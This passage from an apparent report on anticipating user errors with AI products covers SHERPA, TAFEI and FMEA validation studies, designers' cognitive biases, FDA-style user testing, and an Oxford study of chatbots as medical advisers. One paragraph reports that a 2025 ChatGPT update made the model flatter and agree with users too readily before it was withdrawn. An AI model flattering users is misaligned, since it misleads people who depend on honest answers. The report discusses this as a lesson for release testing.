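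sensitivity = ½ × [hits / (hits + misses) + 1 − false alarms / (false alarms + correct rejections)]

The first fraction is the hit rate, the share of actual errors that the analyst predicted. The second is the share of non-errors that the analyst wrongly predicted as errors. Subtracting it from 1 makes the score higher when there are fewer false alarms.

Suppose that there are 40 possible errors in using the patient-summary tool. The analyst predicts 12 of them, and doctors make nine, of which seven were on the analyst's list. That gives 7 hits, 2 misses, 5 false alarms and 26 correct rejections:

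sensitivity = ½ × (7/9 + 1 − 5/31) = ½ × (0.778 + 0.839) ≈ 0.81

The index runs from 0 to 1, and guessing scores 0.5 on average. An analyst who predicts no errors has no hits and no false alarms, and also scores 0.5, as does one who predicts all 40 possible errors. A score of 0.7 is therefore only 0.2 better than guessing.

The score also depends on how many possible errors there are. If the analyst had divided the task more finely and ended up with 260 correct rejections instead of 26, the same 12 predictions would have scored 0.88. Two scores can be compared fairly only if they come from the same product and the same set of possible errors.

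### The vending machine

Stanton and Baber tested SHERPA and TAFEI on a chocolate vending machine. Three groups of 36 novices predicted the errors people would make when buying a 24p bar with a 50p coin. Everyone attended a lecture on human error covering slips, lapses and mistakes. One group then relied on its own judgement, while the other two had an hour's training in SHERPA or TAFEI.

The researchers compared the predictions with 75 purchases by people who did not know that anyone was watching. These buyers made nine types of error, such as pressing the wrong number or leaving their change behind.

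| Method | Average hits (out of 9) | Average false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Own judgement | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| TAFEI | 4.3 | 1.5 |
| SHERPA | About 6 | 15.4 |

The first two rows come from Stanton and Baber's *Validating TAFEI*. For SHERPA, Baber and Stanton give a hit rate of 68%, and they take the number of false alarms from an earlier experiment by Stanton and Stevenage. The text of *Validating TAFEI* also gives lower hit rates, 39% for TAFEI and 25% for unaided judgement, calculated by dividing by 11 error types. The paper's tables and appendix show nine types, and dividing by nine gives 48% and 31%.

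On these figures, about seven in ten of the errors on a typical SHERPA list did not occur, compared with one in four on a TAFEI list. Novices using SHERPA tend to include an error mode when in doubt, whereas with TAFEI they can list only moves between the machine's states.

Stanton and Baber worry that too many false alarms could ruin a method's credibility. Harris and colleagues argue that more false alarms are acceptable in a safety-critical industry if the number of hits also rises. Their argument is convincing for a cockpit or a hospital, where a missed error could kill someone and checking a false alarm only takes some time. A team designing a chocolate machine can be less thorough, because a missed error would do less harm.

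Some false alarms may also be real errors that are too rare to appear in 75 purchases. For example, 13 of the 36 novices using TAFEI predicted that buyers would forget to take their chocolate. This counted as a false alarm because none of the observed buyers forgot, though other buyers surely have.

The TAFEI group repeated the exercise twice, at weekly intervals. Its average hits rose from 4.3 to 5.4 and its sensitivity from 0.73 to 0.79. (The averages for unaided judgement correspond to a sensitivity of about 0.64.) But the novices predicted errors for the same machine each time, and between sessions they could look at the errors the researchers had observed.

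Only one novice predicted in the first session that buyers would push the flap too early, but 11 did in the second and 14 in the third. Some of the improvement probably came from learning the answers, which a team working on an unreleased product can't do. Even with this help, the novices missed 40% of the error types in their last session.

### The ticket machines

In an earlier study, *Human error identification techniques applied to public technology*, Baber and Stanton (1996) checked predicted errors against more than 300 transactions at ticket machines on the London Underground. They concluded that the predictions compared favourably with the observed errors and took far less time to produce than the observations. The predictions came from only two analysts, both experts.

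Later accounts disagree about the hit rates:

- In *Error by design*, Stanton and Baber write that there were 15 error types "associated with ticket purchase". TAFEI predicted ten of them, all of which occurred. SHERPA predicted 12, of which nine occurred.
- In their paper on the theory of TAFEI, Baber and Stanton write that all 15 types occurred, which gives hit rates of 67% for TAFEI and 80% for SHERPA.
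- Baber and Stanton, in *Rewritable Routines in Human Interaction with Public Technology*, give TAFEI a hit rate of 80% and agree that everything it predicted occurred.

The first and third accounts are consistent if the 15 types include the three that SHERPA predicted but that did not occur. In that case, only 12 types occurred, of which TAFEI predicted ten (83%) and SHERPA nine (75%). The second account would then be wrong to treat all 15 as observed errors.

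However, *Validating TAFEI* gives the experts' sensitivity as 0.8, which fits the second account better, since ten hits, five misses and no false alarms give 0.83. The abstract of the 1996 paper gives no hit rates that would show which account is right. TAFEI's hit rate was therefore between 67% and 83%, and both accounts report no false alarms.

These are the best results for either method, but they warrant some caution because the analysts had developed TAFEI themselves. Baber had also co-written a 1994 study of the errors people made at the machines, so he may already have known some of the errors to predict.

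A separate study, *Error analysis of ticket vending machines* (1998), supports the general result. It describes a brief inspection of three kinds of machine at London stations, followed by two long periods of observation five years apart. The inspection predicted much of the pattern of errors, though some errors remained unexplained. The paper recommends the method for "relatively simple interfaces such as these".

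The ticket buyers' errors included false beliefs as well as slips. Baber and Stanton report that people tended to treat every machine as if it gave change, although a display about a metre above the machine showed whether it did. Others tried to insert money before choosing a ticket, as they would at a machine selling sweets. An observer could recognise these errors because the machine's state showed that the buyer was wrong.

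### Pilots' errors and pooled predictions

Harris and colleagues applied SHERPA to a more complicated task, an automatic landing in a modern airliner. Eight engineering graduates with no background in aviation received a task analysis, photographs of the controls and a demonstration on a flight simulator. They predicted the errors pilots would make, and did so again four weeks later. Their average sensitivity was 0.68 the first time and 0.71 the second.

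For comparison, 46 pilots of the same type of aircraft reported in a questionnaire 57 kinds of error that they had made or knew of. The most common, which 78% admitted to, was adjusting the heading knob when they meant to change the speed. Half a century earlier, Chapanis had traced a very similar error to the switches of the B-17.

When the researchers pooled the eight analysts' predictions, they counted 52 hits, 5 misses, 4 false alarms and 179 correct rejections, which gives a sensitivity of about 0.94. This result is not comparable with the individual ones, so it is weaker evidence for using several analysts than it seems. In the first round, each analyst had between 29 and 86 false alarms. A list that combines everyone's predictions has at least as many false alarms as any single analyst's list, so the researchers must have counted the pooled predictions differently.

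The questionnaire also favoured SHERPA, because the researchers drew many of its questions from the same task analysis that they gave the analysts. Pilots could add other errors, but an error missing from the task analysis was less likely to appear in either the predictions or the pilots' answers.

More analysts should still find more errors, since each can catch some that the others missed. The choice of method also matters. Stanton describes a comparison of four methods for predicting errors caused by design. Pooling results from several analysts and methods gave better predictions than three of the methods did alone, but the fourth, HET, outperformed the pooled results. HET was developed for aviation, so using error modes suited to the product may improve predictions as much as adding analysts.

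### Two hospital teams

FMEA has done less well in the one hospital process where researchers tested its predictions. Shebl and colleagues compared two teams' ratings with incident reports. The teams worked in two large teaching hospitals run by the same organisation, and each analysed how staff prescribe, give and monitor vancomycin and gentamicin. Both described the process in five main steps and listed 50 possible failures, but only 17 failures were on both lists. Their scores also differed so much that the teams would have tackled different problems first.

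The teams understood the process well. A researcher who followed pharmacists around the wards for two weeks, and also watched nurses and doctors, recorded the same main steps as the teams had. The teams made their mistakes when they tried to imagine how those steps could fail.

The hospitals' database contained 22 relevant incidents from three years. Thirteen (59%) were of types the teams had predicted. Seven of the other nine were omitted doses, the most common type of incident in the database, which neither team had listed. In the remaining two, a doctor had prescribed the drug by the wrong route. SHERPA would have given the teams a better chance of thinking of omitted doses, because analysts using it consider the error mode "operation omitted" for every action.

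Shebl and colleagues also invited 56 staff to review the predictions, but only three replied, all senior doctors. One pointed out that the teams had left out important failures in checking allergies and recording patients' weight and age. Another was content with the list. Three reviewers are too few to show how complete the list was.

The incident reports are a poor record of what happened on the wards. The researchers cite one comparison in which reporting systems detected about 6% of the harmful events found by a systematic review of patients' records, and another in which spontaneous reports identified 1% of prescribing errors. Staff may also report some errors more readily than others. If omitted doses are easier to notice because they leave a gap in the patient's chart, they will be overrepresented in the database.

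The 59% is therefore only a rough estimate of the teams' hit rate. Their false alarms can't be counted, because a predicted failure that is missing from the database may have happened but gone unreported. Even so, the teams did fail to predict the missed doses. These happened at least seven times, and a nurse or pharmacist could easily have recognised the problem if someone had mentioned it.

### How far experts agree

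Usability specialists often inspect an interface using a short list of general principles, called heuristics, without a step-by-step method. Several writers claim that five to eight evaluators can find up to 80% of the usability problems this way. Stanton and Baber point out that this usually means 80% of the problems that the evaluators found between them, or that an expert found with the same technique, so a problem that users have but no expert thinks of does not lower the figure.

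The claim also implies that any two evaluators agree rather little. Suppose that each evaluator independently finds a proportion *p* of the problems. Together, *n* evaluators will find

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

For five evaluators to find 80% of the problems together, each has to find about 28%. With eight evaluators, each has to find about 18%. Two such evaluators would share only 10% to 16% of the problems on their combined list. Real evaluators probably agree more than this, because some problems are obvious to everyone. The hospital teams, which had several members each, shared 17 of the 83 failures on their combined list, or 20%.

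Experts in a structured method may agree better. Baber and Stanton report a correlation of about 0.9 between two expert users of SHERPA and TAFEI. Novices were less consistent, even when compared with their own earlier results. In the vending-machine experiment, TAFEI novices' sensitivity scores correlated at 0.46 between the first and second sessions and at 0.67 between the second and third. These last two figures compare only scores, and two lists of predicted errors can have the same score while containing different errors.

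Researchers also disagree about whether expert inspection can replace trials with users. Stanton and Baber cite one study in which trials did better, another in which heuristics did better, and a third in which checklists did better than both.

If two people or groups list possible failures separately, the overlap between their lists gives an idea of how much both have missed. Ecologists use a similar calculation to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping, multiplying the two totals and dividing by the number of animals caught both times. For the hospital teams, this gives 50 × 50 / 17, or about 147 failures, of which the teams had listed 83. The true number could well be higher, because obvious failures tend to end up on both lists, which increases the overlap and lowers the estimate. The calculation estimates how many failures such teams could think of, and some of these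 may never occur.

### Applying the scores to AI products

Stanton and Baber could calculate the TAFEI novices' sensitivity because the vending machine had a limited number of states. Its transition matrix had 78 cells, so they could find the number of correct rejections by subtraction. Nobody can draw up a complete matrix for a chatbot, or count the errors that could have happened but did not. A team could choose a total number of possible errors, but a larger total would give the same predictions a better score.

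An AI team can calculate two simpler figures without counting correct rejections. In the example at the start of this section, the hit rate was 7 out of 9 (78%), and the share of predictions that came true was 7 out of 12 (58%). Both figures are harder to interpret for an AI system than for a ticket machine.

Deciding when to stop observing users is difficult. At the London ticket machines, 90% of the error types appeared in the first 20 transactions, and no new ones appeared after 75. An open-ended assistant has no such limit, because people keep finding new uses for it. A hit rate from the first month may fall in the second as users make new types of error. The team can check for this by counting the new error types in each batch of, say, 100 sessions. If the count stays high, the hit rate is only provisional. New error types are more likely to become rare for a tool with one narrow task,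 such as summarising records before a prescription.

Errors of judgement are also harder to observe. Researchers in the vending machine study could watch people press the wrong button, and they also interviewed buyers. To spot a doctor acting on a false summary, an observer has to compare the summary with the patient's record. If nobody does this, unpredicted errors go unnoticed and the hit rate looks higher than it is. Predicted errors can go unnoticed too, and the team then counts them as false alarms.

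The score also depends on how specific the listed predictions are. "The user accepts a false answer" will prove correct for almost any chatbot, but it is too vague to help designers. "The doctor takes silence about allergies to mean there are none" is more useful and more likely to turn out wrong. For a fair score, the team should decide how specific its entries must be before it sees any results. Someone who has not read the list should then sort the observed errors into types, so that the predictions don't influence the sorting.

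The existing scores are weak evidence of how well the methods would predict errors in using AI. Most of the nine vending-machine errors were things like pressing the wrong button or forgetting to turn a handle, not errors of judgement. Stanton and Baber noted that TAFEI had mostly been used on single devices with one user and a clear sequence of separate steps, and they doubted that a novice could successfully analyse a complex system.

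The trials of fAIlureNotes, Farsight and RiskLens can't fill this gap, because none followed a product into use. The repeated analyses of the Radiation Planning Assistant suggest that lists of possible failures for AI products are slow to become complete, but the analyses don't show how many of the listed failures happen in clinics.

None of these scores reflects how harmful an error is. A team that predicts eight of nine errors has the same hit rate whether the one it misses is minor or fatal. The hit rate is therefore worth calculating separately for errors that could cause serious injury, even if there are too few of them for a precise figure.

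## Why designers misjudge their users

The two hospital teams that left omitted doses off their lists must have known that patients sometimes miss a dose. Psychologists and sociologists have studied several reasons why people overlook such errors, and each reason tends to produce a different kind of gap in an error list. Other errors reach users because the company releases the product even though someone on the team predicted them.

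### Experts underestimate what beginners find hard

People who know something find it hard to imagine not knowing it, which psychologists call the curse of knowledge. In 1999, when mobile phones were still unfamiliar to many people, Pamela Hinds tested this by asking participants to estimate how long a beginner would take to learn phone tasks such as saving and erasing a voicemail message. As the training company OpenSesame describes the study, the more expert people were, the more they underestimated the time. The experts divided the task into the same number of steps as beginners did, so they had misjudged how hard each step would be to learn rather than overlooked any steps.

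Hinds tried to improve the estimates by having experts recall how they had learned the skill and by giving them a list of common beginner problems, but neither helped. Explicit warnings about the curse of knowledge don't remove it either. *The "curse of knowledge" when predicting others' knowledge* reports four experiments with trivia questions and describes the effect of people's own knowledge on such estimates as consistent. *Adaptation and Fallibility in Experts' Judgments of Novice Performers* (Larson and Billeter, 2017) found that expertise can also make competition judges less accurate in judging how well others perform.

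In an error list, this misjudgment is likely to distort the ratings of how probable each error is. The developers of the patient-summary tool know that a summary that lists no allergies means only that the model found none. They might include the error of a doctor concluding that the patient has no allergies, but rate it as improbable because the difference is so obvious to them. Hinds measured estimates of time, not of error, so applying the finding to error ratings is an extrapolation. But the list of beginners' problems did not correct the time estimates, which suggests that reading about users may not correct a team's ratings either.

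### Other people seem to choose as we do

In *The "False Consensus Effect"*, Ross, Greene and House (1977) asked 80 Stanford students to walk around campus for half an hour wearing a sandwich board that read either "Eat at Joe's" or "Repent". Students could refuse and still get credit for taking part, and 60% agreed. On average, those who agreed estimated that 62% of students would agree, while those who refused estimated 33%.

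The students also rated the personalities of two people, one said to have agreed and the other to have refused. Students who had refused drew stronger conclusions about the person who agreed than about the one who refused, while students who had agreed drew about equally strong conclusions about both. Those who refused thus tended to treat the opposite choice as a sign of an unusual character.

A developer who always checks a summary against its sources may expect most doctors to do the same, and so leave skipped checks off the list of possible errors. If a doctor then skips the check, the developer may blame carelessness and recommend training, although the real cause could be that checking takes ten minutes.

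In a questionnaire that Ross and colleagues gave to another 80 students, the effect was fairly strong for political expectations but unreliable for everyday activities such as playing tennis. Some projection is reasonable, since a person's own choice is at least a little evidence about what others would do. It becomes a problem when better evidence is available and the team ignores it. In later experiments by other researchers, people continued to project their own answers onto others even when they had statistics about the group.

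### Omissions are hard to see

A fault tree is a diagram that starts with a failure and branches into its possible causes. In *Facts vs. Fears*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) describe experiments they published in 1978 with a fault tree for a car that won't start. The full tree had six main branches, such as the battery and the fuel system, and a seventh for "all other problems". Some participants saw the full tree, and others saw one with three of the six main branches missing. All of them read that the categories probably did not cover every possibility, then estimated what share of starting failures belonged to each branch.

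If people had noticed what was missing, they would have moved its share to "all other problems". They moved only a small part of it:

| Participants | Branches removed | Share given to "other" | Share that would have covered the missing branches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| 16 car mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 21.5% | 44.1% |

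The mechanics had about 15 years' experience on average. They knew that ignition systems fail, but they still assigned most of the missing branches' share of failures to the branches they were shown. In a second study, people who saw a shortened tree also judged starting failures to be less likely overall. A short error list could therefore make a product seem safer than a long one would.

The way a list divides causes can also affect how much weight people give them. In the original paper, *Fault Trees* by Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (reprinted in 2012), people gave a cause more weight when the diagram showed it as two branches instead of one. If a team splits the omitted check into three rows and leaves the missed allergy as one, it may worry more about the check only because of the layout.

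Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three possible explanations for the original result. The missing causes may not come to mind, people may be unsure which branch a cause belongs to, or they may trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important. Telling reviewers that a list is only a draft would address this trust, but it would not help them much to think of missing causes.

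The causes that come to mind tend to be dramatic. Slovic and colleagues cite a study of two American newspapers that printed about three times as many articles about homicides as about deaths from disease, although disease killed almost a hundred times as many people. Estimates of how often each cause kills correlated at about 0.70 with the number of deaths the papers reported. The newspapers may have followed public interest as well as shaped it, but in either case a team that relies on memory will probably think of dramatic errors first.

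### Designers take themselves as the model user

The sociologist Madeleine Akrich noticed that designers often put aside their professional role, imagine themselves as ordinary users and rely on their own reactions. Akrich called this the "I-methodology". It resembles the false consensus effect, but because it is a way of working, a company can encourage or forbid it.

In *Configuring the User as Everybody* (2004), Nelly Oudshoorn, Els Rommes and Marcelle Stienstra studied the design of two Dutch virtual cities, early online services meant for the general public. Because the services were for everybody, the designers had no particular group to learn about, so they relied mainly on their own interests and skills. The results suited people like the designers, who were mostly men. Two case studies can't establish how common this is, but a general-purpose chatbot is also a product for everybody,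 and its developers face the same temptation.

Designers are also unusually good at using their own products. *Medical Device Use-Safety* (Kaye and Crowley, 2000), a guidance document for the FDA, warns that developers, sales staff and people who took part in earlier studies can often handle complex devices much better than typical users. They adapt to unexpected events and compensate for design faults. If a company tests a product on its own employees, they may avoid an error so easily that nobody records it.

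Designers miss the errors caused by differences between themselves and their users. Kaye and Crowley give the example of blood glucose meters with very small displays. Diabetes had damaged many users' eyesight, so they had difficulty reading the results. Later models had larger displays. With a language model, the differences that matter may be less visible. A developer knows that rewording a question can change the answer, and may reword it without thinking whenever an answer looks odd. A user who doesn't know this will assume the system would give the same answer however the question was worded.

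### A new tool changes the work

Even designers who perfectly understand how their users behave today have to predict what those users will do once they have the new tool. David Woods and Sidney Dekker study human error in aviation and other risky work. In *Anticipating the effects of technological change* (2000), they argued that descriptions of future work tend to be vague, vary from person to person and have little basis in evidence, yet people are confident in them.

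One case was a proposal to let aircraft choose their own routes, with air traffic controllers intervening only when there was trouble. This appeared to give controllers less to do. But when experienced practitioners worked through invented incidents under the new rules, they found that controllers would face a dilemma. If controllers intervened early, they would have little evidence to justify it, and if they waited for the evidence, they might have too little time left to act. An analysis of the controllers' existing job would have missed this dilemma, because it arose only under the new rules.

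Slovic and colleagues list failing to anticipate how people will respond to safety measures as one way experts become overconfident. Dams and levees made floods rarer, so people felt safe enough to build on the flood plain. The floods that still occurred then did so much more damage that the average yearly loss rose.

In the task analysis for the patient-summary tool, the doctor checks each summary against the record. If the tool saves time, the hospital may give each doctor more patients, leaving no time for checking. New doctors may also get less practice in reading full records and become worse at spotting omissions. Both changes make the errors already on the list more likely without being errors themselves, so a team that lists only today's steps will underestimate how often those errors will happen.

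### Companies divide up the knowledge

Predicting an error may require facts held by different people, as with the scanned allergy letters. For *Human-AI Guidelines in Practice* (2022), Subramonyam, Im and colleagues interviewed 21 designers, engineers, data scientists and managers at 14 organisations. In ordinary software, designers specify what users need and engineers build it, and neither has to know much about the other's work. The interviews suggest that this division works badly for AI because it hides details that both sides need.

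The order of the work makes designers more likely to misjudge users. Subramonyam and colleagues found that AI projects rarely began with users' needs, and that designers more often had to find a use for something the model could already do. The teams interviewed for the HAX Playbook, who often skipped early prototypes, would have had the same difficulty. By the time anyone asks what users might do wrong, the company has already chosen the model and its data. The more successful teams put off committing to a solution and deliberately exchanged low-level details, such as the model's raw output.

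### The failures-of-imagination argument

In *Overcoming Failures of Imagination in AI Infused System Development and Deployment*, Boyarskaya, Olteanu and Crawford (2020) group many of these problems under the term "failures of imagination". They borrow the phrase from the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke, who used it for visions of the future too limited to capture what actually happens. They conjecture that such failures are often the reason researchers and developers do not anticipate harm from AI.

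To see what people did anticipate, they read 35 papers accepted by NeurIPS, a large AI conference that in 2020 began to require statements about the wider impact of submitted work. Some authors considered several groups of people and admitted what they did not know. Others counted only benefits to companies or governments, considered harm only from war or mass disaster, or blamed any misuse on users' bad intentions. One paper acknowledged that its method might fail and confuse engineers, but claimed that "it will not bring about any negative ethical or societal consequences".

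Boyarskaya and colleagues doubt that longer checklists will solve the problem, since a general one ignores the differences between products and may narrow what people consider. They recommend considering everyone the system affects, including people who never use it, and how each could interact with it or be subject to it. They also point out that people reuse general tools for new purposes. Developers first built classifiers that detect positive and negative language to assess product reviews, and others later used such classifiers to predict suicidal intent.

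The statements are fairly weak evidence for the conjecture, because they contain only what the authors chose to write. Boyarskaya and colleagues observe that some authors treated the statement as a sales pitch. An author who wants a paper accepted has a reason to leave out a harm they had imagined.

### Hindsight, and harms that somebody foresaw

The argument also depends on the harms having been foreseeable, and people are poor judges of that once they know what happened. Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth published an early study of this hindsight bias in 1975, cited in Conversable Economist's *The Curse of Knowledge* (2021). Students estimated the chances of various outcomes before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union. Afterwards, they tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they actually had to events they believed had happened. According to the encyclopedia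 article *Curse of knowledge*, Fischhoff's other work from that year found that people did not notice how knowing an outcome affected them, and could not ignore it even when they were aware of the effect.

After the case of the man who ate bromide, it seems obvious that someone might mistake a cleaning tip for a recipe. Beforehand, this was one of an enormous number of ways to misapply a chatbot's answer, and a list of them all would have been useless. The general error of applying an answer from one setting in another was much easier to foresee than this particular case.

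Another objection is that designers may foresee a problem and still not act on it. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter users and agree with them too readily, then withdrew it within days. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the company wrote that staff had been discussing this risk for some time, and that some expert testers had felt the new model's behaviour was slightly off. But its release tests included none for flattery, and users in a trial had liked the update, so the company went ahead. More imagination would have helped little here unless it had also led OpenAI to give testers' doubts more weight against favourable numbers.

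Dated records could settle many such cases. If the error appears in a list, a meeting note or a tester's report from before the release, someone foresaw it, and the question is why nobody acted. A missing record is harder to interpret, because a team may avoid writing down a risk if a court could later read the document.

To test whether critics are relying on hindsight, researchers could describe the product as it stood before release to comparable designers, tell only half of them about the incident, and ask them all to list likely user errors. The error was foreseeable if the uninformed designers often list it, but the critics are relying on hindsight if only the informed designers think it likely. To study deadlines, researchers could give some teams more time and compare the teams' lists and remedies. A longer list from the teams with more time would suggest that the others had not had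 time to think, while an unchanged list with more errors fixed would suggest that they had already known about the problems.

Two studies from 2026 give the imagination argument some support. The specialists who accepted language models' suggestions about how the Radiation Planning Assistant could fail had not thought of those failures themselves, but knew enough to recognise them as credible. The RiskLens participants had no release date to meet, yet they felt that past incidents had made their plans more complete. Both results are open to the hindsight objection, since a suggestion may look obvious once someone reads it.

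### Structured methods and varied teams

A structured method helps most with errors that people know about but don't think of, as SHERPA did with the vending machine. It is less likely to correct the ratings, given that Hinds's experts gained little from a list of beginners' problems. The fault-tree experiments also suggest that people will trust a method's categories too much, which is another reason for team members to list errors on their own first.

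Adding different kinds of people to a team can correct for false consensus when their mistakes go in opposite directions, but not when they all make the same mistake. The sandwich-board experiment shows both cases. With the "Repent" board, half of the students agreed to wear it. Those who agreed guessed that 64% would, and those who refused guessed 23%, so the average guess was about 43%, closer to the truth than either group's. With the "Eat at Joe's" board, 70% agreed, but the two groups guessed 61% and 43%. Both guesses were too low, so averaging them gave a worse estimate than the guess of those who agreed. Designers, engineers and managers at an AI company all know that language models make things up, so they may all overestimate how many users know it.

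### Analysis by the people affected

People outside the company may not share its assumptions. In *AI Failure Cards*, Tang, Zhi and colleagues (2024) worked with people affected by an algorithm that a US county had used for more than three years to help allocate housing to homeless people. The algorithm estimates how likely it is that an applicant who remains without housing for a year will visit an emergency room more than four times, enter a publicly funded psychiatric ward or go to jail. Applicants with higher scores get priority.

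Two local service providers helped design the method and collected 45 cases in which people in the community felt that the algorithm had failed someone. The team grouped these by cause and turned them into comic strips, because many participants had difficulty reading. Homeless people, front-line workers and policy advocates then discussed the strips in workshops. One strip dealt with poor proxies, which are measurements that don't reliably reflect what they are meant to measure. For example, a person who avoids hospitals may have few medical records and so appear to need housing less. County staff can use an alternative assessment based on applicants' own answers, but the county generally discourages this.

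A worker who accepts a misleadingly low score is overrelying on the algorithm, and the people who see the consequences are well placed to explain how this happens. Participants said the cards helped them understand why failures happened, and they described remedies they already used, such as contesting decisions. But the algorithm was already in use and the workshops started from known failures, so the study is better evidence that affected people can analyse errors than that they can predict them.

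Tang, Zhi and colleagues cite criticism that participatory projects often depend on unpaid or badly paid work, and that nobody has clearly defined meaningful participation. A hospital could pay a few patients to check summaries of their own records before the tool's release. They would know about allergies missing from the record, which comparing the summary with the record could not reveal.

### Imagining that the product has already failed

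In a premortem, which the psychologist Gary Klein described in 2007, a team imagines that its project has failed badly. Each member writes down reasons for the failure, and the team collects them. The exercise gives people with doubts a legitimate reason to voice them, so it could bring out errors that somebody has foreseen but not mentioned, as well as errors that nobody has thought of.

Klein cited a 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington for the claim that such exercises make people 30% better at correctly identifying reasons for future outcomes. The study's findings were more modest. When people treated an event as certain, they gave longer explanations with more specific incidents. Whether the event was in the past or the future made little difference. Longer and more specific explanations are useful for an error list, but they are not necessarily correct.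 In a later experiment by Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins, people who did a premortem on a plan for a flu epidemic lost more confidence in it than people who used ordinary criticism or listed pros and cons. This may help an overconfident team, but the experiment did not test whether the participants' doubts were justified.

The instructions should therefore present the failure as a fact. For the patient-summary tool, the team might imagine that six months after its release, an experienced and conscientious doctor prescribed penicillin to a patient who then had a severe reaction. Each member then writes an account of the night from the doctor's point of view, including why prescribing the drug seemed sensible. Setting the story six months ahead lets the team include changes in the work, such as a heavier patient load, and describing the doctor as conscientious rules out carelessness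 as an explanation.

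## Trying the system on people, and on simulated people, before release

User tests can reveal errors that nobody on the team predicted and show that some predicted errors hardly ever happen. They also give a rough idea of how common an error is and whether a mitigation works, which is why the FDA relies on observed use more than on estimates. Teams can run them at every stage, starting before the AI exists.

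### A person behind the curtain

In a "Wizard of Oz" test, participants believe they are using a computer system, but a hidden person writes its replies. For the patient-summary tool, a doctor on the design team could write summaries of invented patients in advance, then answer the participants' follow-up questions from another room. The team tells participants about the deception afterwards.

Designers first used this method because the real system would have taken months to build. Today a team can often build a rough version in a day with an existing language model, but the method is still useful because the hidden person controls which mistakes participants see. To test whether doctors notice a missing allergy, the hidden person can leave one out of the summary, whereas a real model might not make that mistake during the session. However, the hidden person can only make mistakes that someone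 on the team has thought of.

### Formative tests and the validation test

The FDA calls tests during the design phase "formative". In the simplest kind, participants go through the task with a team member and explain what they are thinking. In simulated use, they do realistic tasks more independently, for example on a manikin instead of a patient. A formative test can also cover only one part of the product, such as the allergy line.

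These tests are usually small. Slides published by the US National Academies recommend testing with five to eight people from each distinct group of users for a high probability of finding more than 80% of usability defects. As with expert evaluators, this is only true of common problems.

The results can also mislead in either direction. The FDA warns that participants may be unrealistically well trained, capable or careful. A company can use its own employees in formative tests, but they may hesitate to criticise the device.

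The validation test comes last and has stricter rules. Participants must represent the real users, with at least 15 from each distinct group, and can almost never be employees. They use the final design under realistic conditions, including distractions if these could affect use, and perform every critical task. They get only the training and instructions that real users would have, and nobody tells them to read the instructions. The team decides beforehand what counts as success.

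Participants are not allowed to think aloud in this test, because people don't do so in real use. This rule is particularly important when testing for overreliance, because a doctor who has to explain each step may realise that the summary needs checking and so avoid the error the team is looking for.

Afterwards, the team interviews participants about errors, close calls and difficulties, even if they completed the task. If the test reveals errors in a critical task, the company has to provide data showing that its changes work, not just promise better instructions or more training. According to Research Collective, the 2026 edition of the guidance keeps this framework.

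### Why small tests miss rare errors

The formula for how many problems a group of evaluators will find also gives the chance that a test reveals an error. If the error affects 1 user in 100, the chance that at least one of 15 participants makes it is 1 − 0.99¹⁵, or about 14%, so most tests of that size would miss it.

| Users affected | 5 participants | 15 participants | 100 participants | 300 participants |
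|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 5% | 14% | 63% | 95% |
| 1 in 10 | 41% | 79% | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| 3 in 10 | 83% | Over 99% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

A test that finds no errors is therefore weak evidence of safety. If none of 15 participants makes a particular error, as many as 18% of users could still make it (the upper limit at 95% confidence). For a product with a million users, that would be 180,000 people.

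With AI products, a team can partly avoid this problem by planting mistakes in the output. Suppose the patient-summary tool omits an allergy in 1 of every 50 summaries, and doctors fail to notice half the time. The use error then occurs in 1 summary in 100, so if 15 doctors each read one ordinary summary, probably none of them will make it. But if every doctor reads a summary with a missing allergy, seven or eight can be expected to overlook the omission.

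The team can separately measure how often the model omits allergies, by comparing many summaries with their records, and multiply the two rates. Most of the summaries in the test should still be correct, or the doctors will become suspicious. The FDA also recommends testing rare situations where an error could cause serious harm, though it admits that these can be hard to identify.

### The Oxford medical study

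*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models help people decide what to do about a medical problem. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student who suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema. They agreed on the best response to each, using a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors then listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

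The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and randomly divided them into four groups. Three groups each had a chatbot running on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly internet search or their own knowledge. Participants imagined themselves in one or two of the scenarios, chose a response and named the conditions they had considered. Each group provided 600 answers. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

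| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the best response |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| People using a model | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |
| Control group | 47% | About 43% |

On average, the models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, while people using them did so in fewer than 34.5%. People using a chatbot did worse at this than the control group, who had none, and were no better at deciding what to do. All four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was. The control group's figures come from heise online's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?*

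A conventional test of medical knowledge would not have revealed this. Bean and colleagues tested the models on the same conditions with 236 questions from MedQA, a set based on medical licensing exams. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on the questions about a scenario while fewer than 20% of the people using that model got the scenario right.

### Where the information was lost

Information was lost at two points. Participants often did not tell the model enough. The researchers read 30 conversations closely. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out some of the necessary information, and the user mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those 16. Across all conversations, the models mentioned a relevant condition 66% to 73% of the time, compared with about 95% when they had the whole scenario.

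The larger loss came after the model had answered. About two-thirds of the conversations contained a relevant condition, but only about a third of the final answers did. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants named an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct, so they chose only slightly better than if they had picked from the models' suggestions at random.

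This second loss includes a good deal of underreliance, since people often left out a correct suggestion. The researchers could detect this because they knew the right answers. Participants had no easy way to tell the correct suggestions from the incorrect ones mixed in with them, so it would be unfair to say they simply ignored good advice.

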